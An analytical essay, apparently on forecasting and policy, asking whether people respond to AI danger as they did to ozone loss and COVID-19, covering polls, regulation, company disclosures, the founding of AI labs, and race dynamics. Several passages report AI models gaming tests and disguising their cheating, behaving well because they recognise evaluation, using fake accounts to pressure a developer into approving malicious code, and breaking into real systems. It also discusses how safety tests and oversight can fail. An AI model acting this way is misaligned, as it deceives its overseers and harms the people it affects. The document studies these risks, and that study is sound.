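In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

These numbers make an "inattentive humanity" hard to believe in, but it is easy to say you are "somewhat concerned", and neither question measured what people would give up to be safer. Public worry has also been a poor guide to policy. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Over the same period, the federal government issued an executive order on AI and then revoked it.

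On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, rather than dangerous AI. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the bills would probably be content if the company paid for its own power station or built in the next county, and neither would make AI any safer. The votes may slow AI a little by making computing power more expensive. If so, a forecaster should allow for that when estimating how fast AI will advance, but not treat it as evidence that people heed warnings of catastrophe. The same caution applies to the lawsuits that at least eight states have brought against OpenAI over chatbots that allegedly harm children and give dangerous medical advice.

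### What changed and what did not

| Kind of response | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | About half of Americans more concerned than excited | About the same | 73% at least somewhat concerned about human survival (a different question) |
| Statements | Extinction statement, Bletchley Declaration | Summits turn from safety to opportunity | Employees' letter, White House accord, Burnham's call |
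| Binding rules | US order to report safety tests | Order revoked, but new duties in California and the EU | Those duties remain, and officials use older laws against AI companies |
| Limits on building dangerous systems | None in US law | None in US law | None in US law, though OpenAI paused some training for weeks |

The Hugging Face incident is a fair test of Hobbhahn's story, in which the public forgets each AI disaster within days. Amodei points out that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Still, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded answers. California was suing four months later. Schubert's guess that people would react more strongly to AI accidents than to oil spills looks right. Hobbhahn also imagined governments passing laws that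 achieve almost nothing, and events since July don't rule that out.

The reaction has been far slower than the one to COVID-19 in March 2020. Four months after the break-in, the United States still has no new federal law on the danger it revealed. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared legislators to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei noted that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law that takes several years to pass may therefore regulate systems that companies have already replaced.

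### Barnett's forecast so far

Barnett forecast a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering AI deception before 2035, and the question is still open. He had in mind tests such as putting a model in a simulation, using a second model as a lie detector, or examining the first model's inner workings for hidden motives. California's law makes developers report some deception after the fact but doesn't require any of these tests, and the White House accord is voluntary.

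Three years without such a rule should lower the forecast a little. If a rule had been equally likely to arrive in any year, a 60% to 90% chance over eleven years would become about 50% to 80% over the remaining eight. But events since July 2026 have made a rule more likely, probably by enough to bring the chance back to roughly Barnett's estimate. AI agents have tried to disguise their cheating on a real test, the head of a leading company is asking Congress to make testing compulsory, and the White House is at least considering binding rules.

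Barnett's forecast is also easier to fulfil than it sounds. The United States only has to adopt the requirements, so the forecast would come true even if a later president revoked them, or if the tests were sensible but failed to catch a model that was good at deceiving its testers.

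## Why the danger from advanced AI may be hard to perceive

The main reply to the charge of sleepwalk bias is that people usually respond to dangers they can see, but the danger from advanced AI is unusually hard to see. Defenders of gloomy AI forecasts argue that the public, which gave up spray cans in the 1970s and stayed at home in March 2020, may therefore do far less about AI. Schubert allowed for this in 2016, naming artificial general intelligence as a possible example of a danger that people would sleepwalk into because they could not observe it well. The reply combines several claims about AI, and events since 2023 support some much better than others.

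### Smoke that nobody reports

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968. Students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. They reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of reacting, all three would have done nothing only one time in 64.

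Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He argued that AGI would never have such an alarm, because people could always dispute the signs that it was near.

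He gave several reasons to expect disputes. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people concluded that chess was easier than they had thought, and they could say the same of any later achievement. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to predict it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. AI researchers also gave very different dates depending on how survey questions were worded. In 2017 they put a 50% chance on machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but on machines being able to take over every *occupation* only within 121 years.

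Barnett objected that concern had spread anyway, and later polls support him. People can now say they are worried without looking foolish, and this happened without an agreed alarm. Yudkowsky had expected any general panic to be a coincidence, set off by a Hollywood film. Barnett thought the timing in 2023 suggested that people were reacting to the impressive new language models instead.

The narrower claim that nobody agrees on what sign should trigger action has held up better. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had unusual access to the company, agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

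One reader, commenting under *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, suggested that people leave the building when an alarm rings largely because schools have drilled them since childhood. A government could similarly choose a fairly arbitrary test result in advance, decide what it would do if a model reached it, and rehearse the response. But the reader noted that safety work should start before any alarm sounds.

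### Good behaviour in tests

Warnings also depend on being able to detect the danger. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) contrasts AI with cars. Engineers crash cars into walls, and the damage is a fairly good guide to what would happen in a real accident. But an AI system that could pursue aims of its own might behave well during a test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

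Karnofsky compares this to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials caught many of his rivals doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had been doping too. Similarly, if a company changes how it trains an AI system and then catches it deceiving people less often, the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

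A second problem is that some situations can't be tested safely. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Testers could discover this by driving the cars on ordinary roads. But nobody can safely test what an AI system would do with a real chance to take power, because the test would require giving it that chance.

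A good result should therefore reassure a company less if the system can recognise a test. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is misaligned. A well-behaved system passes the safety test 95% of the time, while a misaligned one that mistakes the test for real life passes only 10%.

| How often a misaligned system recognises the test and behaves like a good one | Chance that it is misaligned after it passes |
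|---|---|
| Never | 3% |
| Half the time | 12% |
| Always | 20% |

In the bottom row, the company has learned nothing from the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. But it lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

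METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, thought its evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited capability will not last as models become more capable.

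Even an improvement in a model's behavior can be hard to interpret. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and the company disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models could tell that it was a test. The institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

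Barnett responds that evidence about deception will accumulate. Researchers can deliberately train small models to deceive and then see which methods catch them, and if none work, he expects regulators to notice and adapt. Karnofsky worried in 2022 that models were then too simple to show deception, like mice in a study of human medicine. This is less of a problem now, as the Hugging Face agents showed when they disguised their cheating.

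So far, then, people have been able to see a good deal of misbehaviour. But the pessimists' claim is about more capable systems, and evidence from current ones can't settle it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a LessWrong post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

### Ten doublings while a law is passing

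METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the length of task that models can finish half the time grows tenfold in a year. Over the three years it might take to draft, pass and enforce a law, it would double ten times, about a thousandfold increase. If models could handle an eight-hour task when legislators began, they could handle one of 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work, when the law took effect. The trend may well not last that long, and a model that can finish long tasks half the time is not necessarily dangerous. But a law designed for the models legislators knew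 when they began would probably be wrong for the models in use when it took effect.

Specialists have trouble keeping up too. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one in five chance that it would be under 15 hours. Seven weeks later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Faster progress also makes progress harder to measure. The estimate for that model was very rough, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart.

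AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post, summarises METR's study of this at Anthropic. Capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

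But speed alone doesn't make a danger hard to perceive. In March 2020, COVID-19 infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days, a rate that would produce about 17 doublings in two months. For AI, two months is about half a doubling. Yet staying at home slowed the virus within weeks, whereas responding to AI would probably require making laws and working out how to make systems safe, both of which are slow compared with AI's progress.

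Fast progress can also attract attention. The northern cod declined slowly enough for officials to argue about it for years, whereas anyone who uses AI can see that this year's models do things last year's could not. If that frightens people, they may respond sooner, as Barnett expects. A commenter on *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* has the opposite worry, and expects a last-minute ban on training larger models to hold for several years at most, because researchers would find methods that need less computing power.

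### A danger nobody remembers

The COVID-19 post named people's strong late reaction to danger the MNM effect, but its writer doubted that the effect would work as well for AI. People have a historical memory of plagues and an evolved disgust at infection that helps them avoid it. No misaligned AGI has ever threatened anyone, so the writer thought one might not provoke as strong a reaction.

Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) point out in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can recall an event that wiped out humanity, so people may underestimate that risk. But the same habit can make them too worried, for instance if they have just watched a film about killer robots. Davies and Roy-Stang review general research on bias and propose experiments to test whether it applies to AI,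 so their account is a plausible guess about how people will react.

Ozone depletion is a good reason to doubt that people must instinctively fear a danger before they act on it. Nobody evolved to fear chlorofluorocarbons, and no earlier generation had lost its ozone layer. People took the danger seriously because scientists linked it to skin cancer, which they already feared. Memories of plague, on the other hand, prompted little action in February 2020, when the danger was in China and the hospitals at home were quiet.

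The philosopher Will MacAskill, whom the COVID-19 post quotes, thinks self-interest should be enough to make governments act. The United States has over 300 million people, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of 3 million American lives. American regulators are willing to spend roughly $10 million to prevent a death, which makes that reduction worth $30 trillion. MacAskill concluded that something would have to go wildly wrong for governments to ignore such a risk. But his argument works only if a government believes the estimated reduction. A government that can't tell whether a policy would lower the risk by a full percentage point or a thousandth of one doesn't know whether the policy is worth $30 trillion or $30 billion.

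### Evidence that belongs to the companies

DuPont, which made ozone-depleting chemicals, could dispute the evidence of ozone loss, but British Antarctic Survey scientists did not need its permission to measure the ozone above their station in 1985. An AI company can often decide whether anyone sees the evidence that its models are dangerous. Outsiders can test a model once the company has released it, but they know about unreleased models, failed safety tests and incidents during training only from what the company tells them.

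Anthropic allowed METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the conclusions in full, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rivals could use it to speed up their own work. This may well be true, and it makes the danger harder to perceive, because publishing the best evidence that AI is advancing dangerously fast may also help others advance.

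Companies can also fail to notice what is in their own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth case, from January, which no outsider could have found and which the company took seven months to find. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

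The same incidents show how much depends on who interprets the evidence. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later retreated from this claim, and that Amodei accepted it could have handled the letter better. The letter's explanation may be partly right, since the error was real. But a company has an obvious interest in preferring that explanation, and legislators had no independent evidence to check it against.

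In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that most of what AI companies say about safety is too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. For example, they publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists who gain little from faster progress can judge it. Researchers at rival companies would benefit too, because they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents.

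Outsiders have been gaining access, which weakens this part of the reply. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that in October Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk staff have, and gave up any veto over what the team publishes about risk. Anthropic could still remove confidential details, and did so in November.

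Companies sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several from the August report, including that unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Such disclosures are some evidence of honesty, but readers can't know what a company has left out. Companies also give access to this information voluntarily, and could withdraw it just when the evidence became most alarming.

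### Getting used to incidents

Yudkowsky doubted that a later, clearer warning would make people act. He proposed a "law of continued failure" and illustrated it with a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords that anyone can read. If thieves reveal a hundred million of the passwords, he argued, the country will not suddenly become sensible, because a sensible country would never have used them. He had also noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" were quite often still planning to give "next year" when the year had passed.

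Earlier disasters show that this tendency has exceptions. Britain's governments had learned something by the time the Delta variant appeared, and Louisiana improved its evacuation plan before Katrina. In both cases, people had lived through a damaging failure that they recognised as their own.

AI companies have also corrected course to some extent. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. The public still remembers the Hugging Face break-in, but it was the first such incident to get so much attention, and people usually get used to things that happen repeatedly.

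Harmless AI incidents should reassure people somewhat. Suppose someone is evenly split between thinking that AI incidents never turn into catastrophes and thinking that each one has a 5% chance of doing so. Ten harmless incidents should lower their confidence in the gloomier view from 50% to about 37%. Anyone who stops paying attention at that point has overreacted. They should be even less reassured if the systems have become more capable over that time, since a harmless failure by a weak model is little evidence that a stronger model's failures will be harmless.

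People meanwhile benefit from AI every day. Karnofsky expects dangerous systems to be useful to businesses and armies, and to look safer than they are, which would make caution difficult. When governments banned CFCs, people kept their refrigerators and only the gas inside changed. It is much less clear that companies could replace the dangerous kinds of AI and keep the useful ones. Davies and Roy-Stang add that people tend to believe claims they hear often, so a company that keeps advertising its products as safe may persuade them even without good evidence.

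### AI compared with ozone and COVID-19

The table compares the three dangers on Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking.

| | Ozone depletion | COVID-19 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of observing | Invisible, but independent scientists could measure it | Hidden for weeks, then obvious in hospitals | Good behaviour is ambiguous, and companies hold much of the evidence |
| Speed | Decades | Infections doubled in days, but distancing worked in weeks | Abilities double in months, and safety research may take years |
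| Salience | Fear of skin cancer, and little to give up | Immediate fear of illness, but heavy costs | Widespread worry, but daily benefits |
| Coordination | A few companies made most CFCs | Each country could protect itself to some extent | Rival companies and countries fear falling behind |
| Technical difficulty | Substitutes took a few years | Distancing needed no invention, and vaccines took under a year | No proven way to make much more capable systems safe |

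AI looks worse than ozone loss and COVID-19 on most rows, but the difference in how easily people can perceive the danger is smaller than it seems. In 1974 nobody had observed any loss of ozone, whereas people have already seen AI agents break into a company without being told to. The gap is wider on coordination and technical difficulty, because ozone was an unusually easy problem and any country could use a crude remedy against COVID-19 at once.

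### Noticing a danger and acting on it

Governments can fail to respond to a danger because they do not perceive it, or because they perceive it but cannot agree on what to do. These failures affect a forecast differently and call for different remedies, such as outside inspectors for the first and treaties for the second.

In the earlier example, a disaster has a 60% risk if nobody responds and a 10% risk if people respond effectively. If those who notice the danger have only a 20% chance of responding effectively, raising the chance that people notice in time from 50% to 90% lowers the overall risk from 55% to 51%. If they have an 80% chance, the same improvement lowers it from 40% to 24%. Convincing people that AI is dangerous therefore reduces the risk much more when they already have a workable response.

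Noticing the danger does not always lead people to stop, since the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement went on building more powerful models. But a government still needs to recognize which systems are dangerous to decide which to stop. Amodei's proposed law would let officials block risky training, but they would need a way to distinguish it from ordinary training. If a misaligned system can pass the same tests as a safe one, officials who are willing to act will have to allow both or block both. They could block both, but a worried public that supports stopping a system known to be dangerous may not support stopping one that has passed every test.

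## Responses to AI warnings that may have raised the risk

Responding to a danger can make it worse, as when a driver looks up, sees a wall, panics and presses the accelerator. The charge of sleepwalk bias assumes that a response reduces the danger, and in the two-branch formula a response was never worse than doing nothing.

Suppose, as before, that a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody responds and a 10% chance if people respond effectively. Suppose also that a harmful response raises the chance to 80%.

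| What people do | How likely | Risk of disaster | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond effectively | 50% | 10% | 5 points |
| Nothing | 20% | 60% | 12 points |
| Respond harmfully | 30% | 80% | 24 points |
| Total | 100% | | 41% |

People are still 80% likely to respond, but the risk is 41%, up from 20%, and more than half of that 41% comes from the harmful response.

Harmful responses change how a forecaster should revise a forecast on learning that people respond more often than expected. In the example, three in eight responses are harmful, so the average risk is about 36% after a response, compared with 60% without one. A forecaster who raises the chance of a response from 40% to 80% should therefore lower the forecast from 51% to 41%. If no responses were harmful, the same correction would lower it from 40% to 20%. If more than five in seven were harmful, the correction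 would raise the forecast.

The 30% figure is made up, and a single warning can lead to both good and bad responses. But people who feared AI founded some of the companies that now lead in building it, and this response may have raised the risk.

### Founding a company out of fear

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer the next year that AI was his number one risk for the century. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best researchers in one team, as the Manhattan Project did, which could take its time because it would have no rival to beat. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

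The hope that a single team would develop advanced AI lasted about five years. In 2014 Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it instead. According to the review, Musk later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and then helped set up a competitor.

That competitor was OpenAI. Early in 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and urged governments to regulate it. By May he thought people almost certainly could not stop AI. He therefore told Musk, in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. In June he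 told Musk that he planned to hold back a letter about regulation until the project was under way.

That month Altman also joked in an interview that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were president he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*).

When OpenAI's founders announced the organization in December 2015, they said donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had proposed the figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. That August, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) had put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two leading institutes studying AI's dangers, at about $1 million each. Donors eventually gave OpenAI much less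 than they had promised, and it also did safety research. Even so, fear of AI had led donors to promise far more money for building it than for studying its dangers.

Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, so he had a reason to make its origins sound noble. But he also expressed fear of Google's AI work in his emails from the time. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another email, published by The Tech Emails, an archive of court exhibits, the senders told Musk they shared his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

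On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, interprets this as Altman retaliating against a critic, so "more than anyone else" may be partly a taunt. The emails suggest that fear of Google mattered more. Still, Altman had little to gain from inventing the other claims, and they fit The Spectator's reporting on DeepMind.

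### An objection OpenAI's founders heard early

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within a week of OpenAI's launch, compared OpenAI's plan to share AI widely to sending every household instructions for an atomic bomb. In the essay's imaginary world, anyone can build the bomb cheaply, and people send out the instructions because they worry that one country will monopolise it. A badly built bomb destroys one hemisphere, and within a week the other is destroyed too.

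In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in court papers sent Musk a link to the post and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, replied that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, although openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever's reply addressed the worry about giving the technology away, but not the worry that another competitor would push the others to move faster.

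Anthropic began in a similar way. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI because they thought it put speed before safety, and started their own company in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need access to the largest models to study them. It acknowledges that safety research could speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and did not release it to the public at first.

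Holding back chatbots did not prevent a race. According to the review of Mallaby's book, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in late 2022 after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Google had built a comparable chatbot by 2021 and kept it from the public, but it announced a rival within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". So the existence of Anthropic, a company founded to be careful, helped make OpenAI and Google less careful.

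### Would someone else have built it?

The obvious defence of these companies is that someone else would have built advanced AI without them. Google had the money and researchers to do it, and Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic and gives heavily to safety research, argues that Anthropic's founders would easily have raised the money elsewhere. According to NonZero Newsletter, no single company can greatly speed up or slow down AI.

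The ChatGPT episode counts against the strong version of this defence, because one company's release changed what its rivals did within weeks. A weaker version, that somebody else would have released a popular chatbot within a few years, is very plausible. If so, the founders brought the race forward by a few years rather than causing it.

Others defend the founders as better than the alternatives. Achiam (2023), who worked at OpenAI and declared his financial interest, judged Altman's record on safety far from perfect but much better than the next most likely outcomes. A company that takes the danger seriously may develop safety methods that others can copy and support laws that a less worried company would fight. But the careless companies remain, and if the least careful developer determines the risk, adding a careful one helps only if the others learn from it or fall behind.

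Suppose each extra year before dangerous AI arrives lets researchers cut the risk by two percentage points, and having a careful company among the leaders cuts it by six. Founding that company then lowers the risk if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than three years, and raises the risk if it brings it forward by more. People who agree that Anthropic's founders were sincere can disagree about both numbers.

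Two kinds of evidence would help show whether these responses raised the risk. Google's internal plans from before November 2022 would show how soon it meant to release a chatbot and how much it meant to spend, and so how much ChatGPT sped up its work. The other is evidence on whether rivals copy careful companies. Anthropic's supporters say that it starts a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish safety frameworks in the months after Anthropic published its own in September 2023. But Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance. The British government had asked companies to publish such policies before the Bletchley summit. It would be stronger evidence if rivals adopted a burdensome safeguard soon after Anthropic did, when no government had asked for it.

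Musk's later reasoning shows how the belief that someone else will build AI can lead people who fear AI to build it themselves. He once called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but in 2023 he founded another AI company, xAI. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he explained in 2025 that AI was coming whatever he did, so he could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant". If everyone who believes this argument acts on it, the technology arrives sooner than any of them wanted.

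### Einstein's letter and the race between states

Legg said in 2011 that awareness of AI risk was too low, but that raising it could be a "double edged sword", because large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

The precedent is a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein on 2 August 1939. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, which began by granting $6,000 for research. The full Manhattan Project followed in 1942.

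By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else stayed. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, a country that Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt had not mentioned. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

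The warning was reasonable in 1939, since German physicists had begun work on uranium that spring. It may have mattered less than its fame suggests. The American effort moved slowly until 1941, when a British report showed that a bomb was feasible, and someone would probably have built one within a decade or so even without the warning. But a government that has started a large project to stay ahead of a rival may not stop when it learns that the rival is far behind.

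Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known warning of this kind about AI. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series, he argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that superintelligence would soon follow, giving a decisive military advantage to whichever country had it first. He discussed the danger of misaligned AI at length. His main remedy was for the United States to protect its AI companies from Chinese spies and keep a lead of a year or two, part of which it could use to work on safety. He expected the government to eventually run its own AI project.

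Aschenbrenner used the history of the atomic bomb to argue for secrecy. In 1940 Szilard persuaded his colleagues not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got their own measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. But secrecy can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

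A forecast that a rival will race can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of two governments scores the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. A government that thinks its rival is 75% likely to hold back expects 3 points from holding back and 2.75 from racing, so it holds back. If an alarming essay lowers that estimate to 60%, it expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. The rival sees this and races too, and both get 2 points instead of the 4 they would have had if both had held back.

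### Did the warning cause the race?

American policy moved in the direction Aschenbrenner wanted. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 Trump ordered a programme to use AI in science and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

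But much of the rivalry began before the essays. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. At most, Aschenbrenner gave officials a reason to want superintelligence in particular.

It is less clear that China was racing for the same thing. Its August 2025 plan set targets for spreading AI through the economy, and a month earlier it had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither rules out a secret project. *Making Sense of the Death Race* notes that engineers now often justify their work by the need to beat China, a reason people did not give when OpenAI began. The Mallaby review similarly suggests that China may be an excuse for a competition people want for other reasons, and notes that countries more hostile to each other than the US and China have agreed on treaties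 against the spread of nuclear weapons.

People who warn about AI can also support competitive policies for the sake of safety. Quartz reports that Amodei's 2026 essay opposed selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party. If withholding chips keeps China well behind, American companies lose less by slowing down. But Chinese leaders may spend more and refuse to negotiate if the policy convinces them that the United States means to dominate them.

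Government records would help greatly in determining whether warnings about AI raised the risk. Historians could trace the origins of the atomic bomb because they eventually read the minutes and letters. For AI, useful records would show what officials read before they made decisions, and whether Chinese spending or secrecy rose soon after American announcements or was already rising. Most of this evidence will stay classified for years.

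### Limits that arrive late

Frightened governments may wait until the last minute to cap the computing power companies can use to train a model. How long such a cap stays effective depends on how fast training methods improve. The research group Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about three each year.

At that rate, a cap set at a tenth of what a dangerous system currently needs lasts about two years before someone can build the system under the cap. Lowering the cap by another factor of ten adds roughly two more years. Governments that act early can set the cap far below the dangerous level, but if they act late, a low cap will outlaw products millions of people already use, so they will tend to set a higher one that fails sooner.

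A cap on AI training that merely wears out leaves the risk about where it was, but a cap can raise the risk if chip factories keep running while it holds. When it fails, the first developer to break it can combine several years' worth of new chips with better methods and make a sudden leap. Without the cap, people would have seen gradually more capable models and had a chance to learn from smaller accidents. The developer who breaks the cap is also likely to be one of the less careful.

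The argument that a cap on training would lead to a leap later has weak points. Companies barred from training larger models have less reason to buy chips, so they may not stockpile many. Better methods also come partly from large experiments, which the cap would prevent. And the delay gives safety researchers time, which could outweigh the harm from the leap. American chip controls offer some evidence that scarcity may encourage efficient methods but still holds companies back. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on about 2,000 of the weaker chips that Nvidia had made to comply with the rules, but its founder said that the shortage of chips was a bigger problem than money.

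Early limits have worked at least once. In 1974 biologists agreed to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed in 1975, after agreeing on workable precautions at a conference at Asilomar in California. Few laboratories could do the work then, and nobody yet had a product to lose.

In 2015 posts, Altman also suggested that beyond a certain point governments could require AI developers to work only on computers cut off from other networks. OpenAI did not cut its most advanced training off from the internet until October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Even the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes is shorter than the time it takes AI's time horizon to double.

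Researchers could test whether a late cap would do harm by comparing how fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls at laboratories that are short of chips and at laboratories that have plenty. If it falls almost as fast at the laboratories short of chips, caps lose their effect quickly and the worry about a sudden leap is serious. If it falls much more slowly there, a late cap is probably better than none.

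### Seat belts and safety tests

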